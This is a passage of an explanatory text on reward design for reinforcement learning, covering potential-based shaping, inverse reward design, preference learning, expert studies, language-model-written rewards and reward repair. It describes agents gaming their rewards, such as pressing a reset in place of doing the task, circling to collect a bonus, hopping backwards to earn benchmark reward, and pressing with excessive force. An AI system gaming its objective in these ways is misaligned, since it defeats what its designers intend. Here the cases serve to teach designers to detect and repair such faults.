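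A loop between two states shows the cancellation. Let A have a potential of 0 and B a potential of 10, with a discount factor of 0.9. Moving from A to B earns $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$, and moving back earns $0.9 \times 0 - 10 = -10$. The move back comes one step later, so its reward is discounted and the round trip earns $9 + 0.9 \times (-10) = 0$. If the designer gave a reward of 9 for reaching B and no penalty for going back, a robot that circled forever would earn a discounted total of about 47.

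Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy for at least one combination of simulator and original reward. In a particular simulator, other changes may be harmless too, such as lowering the reward for an action that was already a mistake. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

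Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, notes that a good potential is an estimate of the best value achievable from each state. On a grid where each step gives a reward of $-1$ and a move succeeds 80% of the time, a square ten moves from the goal might get a potential of $-10/0.8 = -12.5$. If the estimates were perfect, the best action in every state would have an average shaped reward of zero and every other action would have a lower one, so the robot would need to look only one step ahead.

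The proof must account for the end of a run. If a simulator stops every run after 20 steps, the term $\gamma^{20}\Phi(s_{20})$ remains, and the robot can gain by standing somewhere with a high potential when time runs out. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the run removes this incentive.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler bonuses without this guarantee. Knox and his co-authors reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and found that 13 used shaped rewards. None of the eight of these they examined in detail kept the shaping separate from the reward itself or used a method known to be safe.

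A designer can also give the hint without changing the reward. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner makes the same updates if the designer instead adds the potentials to the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is.

### Rewards that suit a limited agent

The shaping theorem is about the best policy, which a limited agent may never find. The optimal reward problem of Singh, Lewis and Barto takes the agent's limits into account. The designer has a goal $U$, a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible rewards and a range of environments, and looks for

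$$r^\dagger \in \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(\text{what the agent does when given } r)\,\big]$$

If an agent can find the best policy for any reward, no reward works better than $U$ itself, but a limited agent may do better with a different one.

Suppose a courier robot plans only two steps ahead and can collect only one of two parcels. A small parcel worth 1 is two steps away along one road, and a large parcel worth 10 is three steps away along another. If the robot's reward is just the value the designer places on each parcel, it takes the small one, because the large one is beyond its planning range. If it also gets a reward of 2 for entering the second road, it goes that way. After one step the large parcel is within range, and the robot goes on to collect it.

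This bonus is right only for a short-sighted robot. One that plans further ahead would find the large parcel without the bonus, and might drive in and out of the second road to collect it repeatedly. A potential of 5 along that road would be safer. Within a two-step plan, the potential at the last step doesn't cancel, so the short-sighted robot still takes the second road. Over a full run it does cancel, so a robot that plans further ahead can't exploit it.

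A computer search for such rewards, like that of Sorg and his co-authors, can evaluate a reward only in the environments it tries. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tests what happens in other environments. Its agents have simulated needs that build up over time, and each step is rewarded by how much it reduces them. The design resembles homeostatic theories of motivation, which trace reward to an organism's need to keep its vital variables within bounds, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) explains.

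The researchers used an evolutionary search to choose the reward's twelve parameters. They then retrained an agent on that reward, with an added action that let the agent reset its needs without penalty. The agent's learning collapsed, and it did worse than an agent trained on the task alone. The search had not included the reset action, so it did not select for a reward that was robust to it.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, agents with a hand-designed reward also learned to press a reset that carried only a small penalty, and they stopped solving the task. Solving it was optimal under that reward, but the learning algorithm didn't find that policy.

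### Agents that choose their own goals

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks where objectives come from and whether an agent could produce its own. In his model, the agent picks a goal state, gets a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and later picks another goal. It chooses goals using a *subjective function*, a higher-level objective that depends on the agent's current state.

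His example is *expected prediction error*. At each step, the agent compares what happened with its estimate $\hat V_g$ of how well it will do at goal $g$:

$$\delta_t = R_g(s_t) + \gamma \hat V_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_g(s_t)$$

This is a shaped reward, with the agent's value estimate as the potential. If the estimate stays fixed, the discounted errors add up to $V_g - \hat V_g$, the true value minus the estimated one. Shaping doesn't change how policies rank for a single goal, but it can greatly change how goals rank against each other. A goal worth 0.9 that the agent already values at 0.9 scores zero, while a goal worth 0.6 that it values at 0.2 scores 0.4. The agent picks the second goal and loses interest in it as its estimate improves.

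Gershman gives five criteria for a good subjective function. The agent should cover many goals, move on to new ones efficiently, reuse calculations it already makes, resist self-deception, and not depend on how the designer describes the state. He argues that expected prediction error meets all five. It resists self-deception because an agent that declared everything rewarding would soon expect reward everywhere, and its prediction errors would fall to zero.

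A courier robot with only this objective would stop making deliveries once it had mastered them. Gershman also suggests giving some weight to value itself, which would keep the robot working. Someone still has to choose that weight and the five criteria, and Gershman acknowledges that in a narrow technical sense any subjective function is as good as any other.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

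Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose *inverse reward design* treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, assume that designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour they truly like in the training environment:

$$P(\hat r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, J_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\big)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is what the robot would do in training under the written reward $\hat r$, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

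Suppose a designer tests a courier robot in a town where it can take ten squares of path or a shortcut across six squares of lawn. The written reward is −1 per path square and −3 per lawn square, so the robot takes the path. The town has no water, and the reward for water is zero by default.

The robot compares two possibilities for what the designer wants. If the true penalty for each lawn square is 3, the path is worth −10 and the lawn −18. If the penalty is only 1, the path is still worth −10 but the lawn is worth −6. For simplicity, suppose the designer could have written only two rewards, one that leads the robot to take the path and one that leads it across the lawn. With $\beta = 0.5$, a designer who cares about the lawn writes the path-producing reward 98% of the time, and one who doesn't writes it 12% of the time. If the robot starts from even odds and is given the path-producing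 reward, it assigns a probability of about 89% that the designer cares about the lawn.

The written reward gives no such information about water, because the robot would have behaved the same way in the training town whether the true penalty for a water square was 0 or 20. So the robot's probabilities for water don't change, even though the written reward sets that penalty at exactly zero.

In a new town, the customer is across two squares of canal or ten squares of path. A robot that takes the reward literally compares 0 for the canal with −10 for the path, and drives into the canal. A robot that maximises expected reward, with a 10% chance that each square of water has a reward of −20, compares −4 with −10 and also drives in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst reward it considers plausible, so the canal scores −40 and the robot takes the path. Such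 comparisons depend on what counts as zero, so they tried several reference points, and average behaviour in training worked best.

The calculation takes a lot of compute because the robot must work out how it would have behaved under every other reward the designer could have written. One shortcut is to take the robot's behavior in training under the written reward and treat it as if the designer had demonstrated it $\beta$ times.

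"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world whose training maps contained dirt and grass but no lava, while 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that used the method mostly avoided the lava, even when nobody had defined a feature for it and the robot received only 50 raw measurements per square. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the known types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

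A drawback of this caution is that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) follows up by asking designers to choose between possible rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer instead writes a separate reward for each environment, and the robot combines them as independent pieces of evidence. Writing a reward for a second training town with a canal would settle the question about water.

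### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can also compare pairs of runs without writing any reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the standard *Bradley–Terry model* of these choices:

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))}}$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the return of run $\tau$. If the returns are equal, each run wins half the time. A lead of 1 wins 73% of the time and a lead of 3 wins 95%. The algorithm works backwards from the choices, so if people prefer one run in 80 comparisons out of 100, it estimates a lead of $\ln(80/20) = 1.39$.

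The model assumes that people make more mistakes when the difference between two options matters less. This is often reasonable, but someone can be certain about a trivial difference. A customer who always prefers the parcel that arrives one minute earlier would produce the same data whether that minute barely matters to them or could save their life.

It also assumes that people judge a run by the rewards in it, which is doubtful for short clips, as the example of the robot at the customer's door showed. An alternative model assumes that people judge by regret, here meaning how far a clip's actions fall short of the best ones. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and the robot walks towards the customer in one five-step clip and away in another. Both clips have a return of −5, but the second adds ten steps to the journey, five out and five back, so its regret is 10. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues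 cite evidence that regret fits people's judgements of short clips better, and they avoid the problem by comparing whole runs.

### How people do at writing rewards

Knox reports that 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021; journal version 2023) found that all eight teams that described how they had designed a reward for self-driving cars had also used trial and error.

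Serena Booth, Knox and others studied the results of this habit in a 2023 experiment with reinforcement learning experts. The experts wrote rewards for a simulated animal that needs to eat but can only eat when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different places. The true measure of success was how much time the animal spent not hungry.

Knox reports that 68% of the experts overfitted their reward to the learning algorithm they were testing with. One expert first tried a reward that scored 138,092 with a particular algorithm, but finally chose a reward that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. Trial and error is in effect an informal search for a reward that suits one limited agent, so it is not surprising that the chosen reward often fails with a different agent. The researchers also ranked many rewards by how well they worked in different learning set-ups, and found little or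 no correlation between the rankings.

Some of the rewards were flawed whichever algorithm was used. When food and water were 15 steps apart instead of 5, 53% of the experts had written rewards whose optimal policies did the task badly. Knox attributes much of this to the habit, shared by 83% of the experts, of rating how desirable each state is without adding up the rewards over time. One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. An animal that stays beside the water and never eats receives 0.3 at almost every step, even though the ratings rank the states sensibly. Whether a trip to the food brings more reward depends on the distance, which the ratings don't reflect.

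The study of driving rewards found similar mistakes by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Everyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison ranked the car that crashed higher. For example, if each step of progress adds 1 and a crash subtracts 1, four steps followed by a crash total 3, while staying parked totals 0.

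A reward can rank the outcomes of a drive correctly and still lead the car to accept too much risk. Suppose a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. To maximize its expected reward, the car should drive whenever its chance of success is above $50/60$, or about 83%, so it would accept almost one crash in six drives. To limit crashes to one in 10,000 drives, the crash penalty would have to be 99,990. Even that penalty may not be enough, because some learning algorithms clip large rewards. If the algorithm limits every reward to between −1 and 1, a success counts as 1 and a crash as −1, so the car will accept a crash on up to half its drives.

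Experts may not be much better at this than anyone else. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared two ways for non-experts to tell a robot what to do. A goal lists the facts that should be true at the end, while a reward gives points for taking certain actions while certain facts are true. Fifteen people each watched videos of three simple robot tasks and tried to write a goal and a reward that would produce the behaviour shown. Another 15 tried to predict behaviour from a given goal or reward. Two small follow-up studies changed the writing task.

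| Task | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Write the objective (45 answers each) | 18% | 47% |
| Same, with videos that highlight facts as they change (15 each) | 73% | 67% |
| Same, with points for facts alone (15 each) | 67% | 67% |
| Predict the behaviour (45 each) | 93% | 91% |

Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier to get right. In the first study, people often listed facts that were true during the task but not at the end, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot finishes by putting it down. Once the videos highlighted these changes, goals did about as well as rewards, and the remaining gap was one answer out of 15.

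People still preferred goals. In the first study, 87% found them easier to specify, and writing a goal took 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for a reward. The tasks had only six or seven facts and no randomness, so the result is weak evidence about rewards that have to balance speed against the risk of a crash.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in reward design. An early example is Eureka, published by Ma and colleagues in 2024. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes a real Eureka run in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards as computer code, and the system trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. Eureka kept the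 best reward, told the language model how that reward's components had changed during training, and asked for a revision.

REvolve (2025) keeps a population of rewards and uses people's preferences to compare the results. CARD (2025) screens new rewards before training by checking that they rank earlier successful runs above failed ones.

The 2026 paper compares six of these systems with equal training budgets on four sets of simulated tasks. REvolve did best on three of the sets, and the other systems were hard to tell apart. The researchers also tested 30 design choices separately, and only four clearly helped. These included summarising the feedback for the language model and keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training. The researchers then combined a few simple choices into two new systems, which ranked first and second over 21 tasks.

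These are benchmark scores, and most of the systems use such a score to choose between rewards. They are solving the optimal reward problem with the benchmark as the designer's goal, so any fault in the benchmark carries over to the rewards they choose. To check for such faults, two of the researchers watched the trained policies. On tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers then hand-wrote simple programs that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place, and these scored about as well.

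In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well but at one point pressed on the simulated arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The force isn't visible to a person watching the video or to a language model that judges by images. On the set of tasks that includes this one, the correlation between human ratings of success and benchmark scores was 0.36, compared with 0.78 on simpler tasks such as pressing buttons. The study had two raters, both of them authors, so its ratings can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs, but the backward hopping is enough to show that those benchmark rewards are faulty.

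### Repairing a reward from comparisons

A faulty reward may need only a small correction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the written proxy and learn a second function $g$ to add to it:

$$\hat r_{\text{new}} = \hat r + g$$

*Preference-based reward repair* starts with the correction $g$ at zero and trains a policy on the proxy reward. People then compare the policy's runs with those of a reference policy. The algorithm fits $g$ to all the comparisons so far, and training begins again with the corrected reward.

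In the earlier example, the run where cars blocked a slip road had an average speed of 54 km/h, compared with 48 in an ordinary run, so the proxy scores the blocked run 6 points higher. A person prefers the ordinary run. For the Bradley–Terry model to predict this choice with 95% probability, the ordinary run must score 3 points higher, so $g$ has to shift the difference by 9 points in the ordinary run's favor.

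The method could add 9 to the ordinary run's reward or subtract 9 from the blocked run's. Adding would also reward whatever mistakes the reference policy makes, so the method penalises any correction to the run the person preferred, which favours subtracting. When the proxy and the person already agree, it penalises corrections to both runs. These penalties fade over time in case the guess behind them is wrong.

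Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their method for repairing rewards on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato simulators, with three training runs for each method. After two corrections, it did much better than every alternative in the pandemic, glucose and tomato simulators and matched the best alternative in traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward from comparisons alone and keeping the policy close to the reference policy. Policies trained on the repaired reward beat the reference policy in all four simulators, and the method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy acted at random. In the glucose simulator, however, much longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

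In these tests, a program made the comparisons instead of people, using the true reward and the same Bradley–Terry formula that the method assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried noisier answers, but random noise differs from the systematic habits of the experts in the animal experiment. They prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof requires error-free comparisons based on regret.

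### Checking a reward by hand

A designer can find many of these mistakes before training anything. Knox suggests choosing a few outcomes that separate success from failure, finding a per-step measure of each that adds up to the right total, and adjusting the weights until the reward ranks outcomes as the designer does.

Suppose a courier robot has to make a delivery to a customer eight blocks away. The first draft of the reward gives 1 for each block driven towards the customer, 10 for a delivery and −5 for a collision, which ends the run. The designer lists four possible runs and ranks them before calculating any returns, so that the numbers can't influence the ranking.

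| Run | Rank by hand | Return, first draft | Return, second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers by the direct route | 1 | 18 | 9.2 |
| Drives four blocks the wrong way, then delivers | 2 | 22 | 8.4 |
| Stays at the depot | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives six blocks, then hits a cyclist | 4 | 1 | −50.6 |

The first draft of the reward ranks four of the six pairs correctly. It ranks the detour above the direct route because, as with the bicycle, driving away is not penalized. It also ranks the collision above staying at the depot. The second draft gives 10 for a delivery, −0.1 for every block driven and −50 for a collision, and it ranks all six pairs correctly.

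*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a metric of how well a reward's ranking matches a person's. The metric covers gambles as well as single runs, and gambles reveal a fault in the second draft. A 90% chance of the direct delivery and a 10% chance of the collision has an expected return of 3.2, so the draft ranks this gamble above staying at the depot. If the company would accept at most one collision in 10,000 drives, the penalty has to be about 92,000. The metric can mislead if people's stated preferences differ from what they believe, so it helps to have several people rank the runs separately.

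A list of runs contains only behaviour that somebody thought of, so the designer should also find the best policy for the reward and watch what it does. The policy can be computed exactly on a small map or found by training on a larger one. The courier robot might cut across a playground, because the reward counts blocks and ignores where it drives. The designer can then add that run to the list, rank it by hand and correct the reward. Whoever judges the runs also needs to see quantities that a video doesn't show, such as force and speed.

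If the policy does well, the designer should repeat the training with a second learning algorithm and a harder map. A reward that works with only one algorithm may be overfitted to it, as happened to the experts who failed with the simulated animal. Knox also recommends keeping any shaping bonus in a separate function and plotting the return with and without it during training. If the return rises with the bonus but falls without it, the robot is probably riding in circles to collect the bonus.
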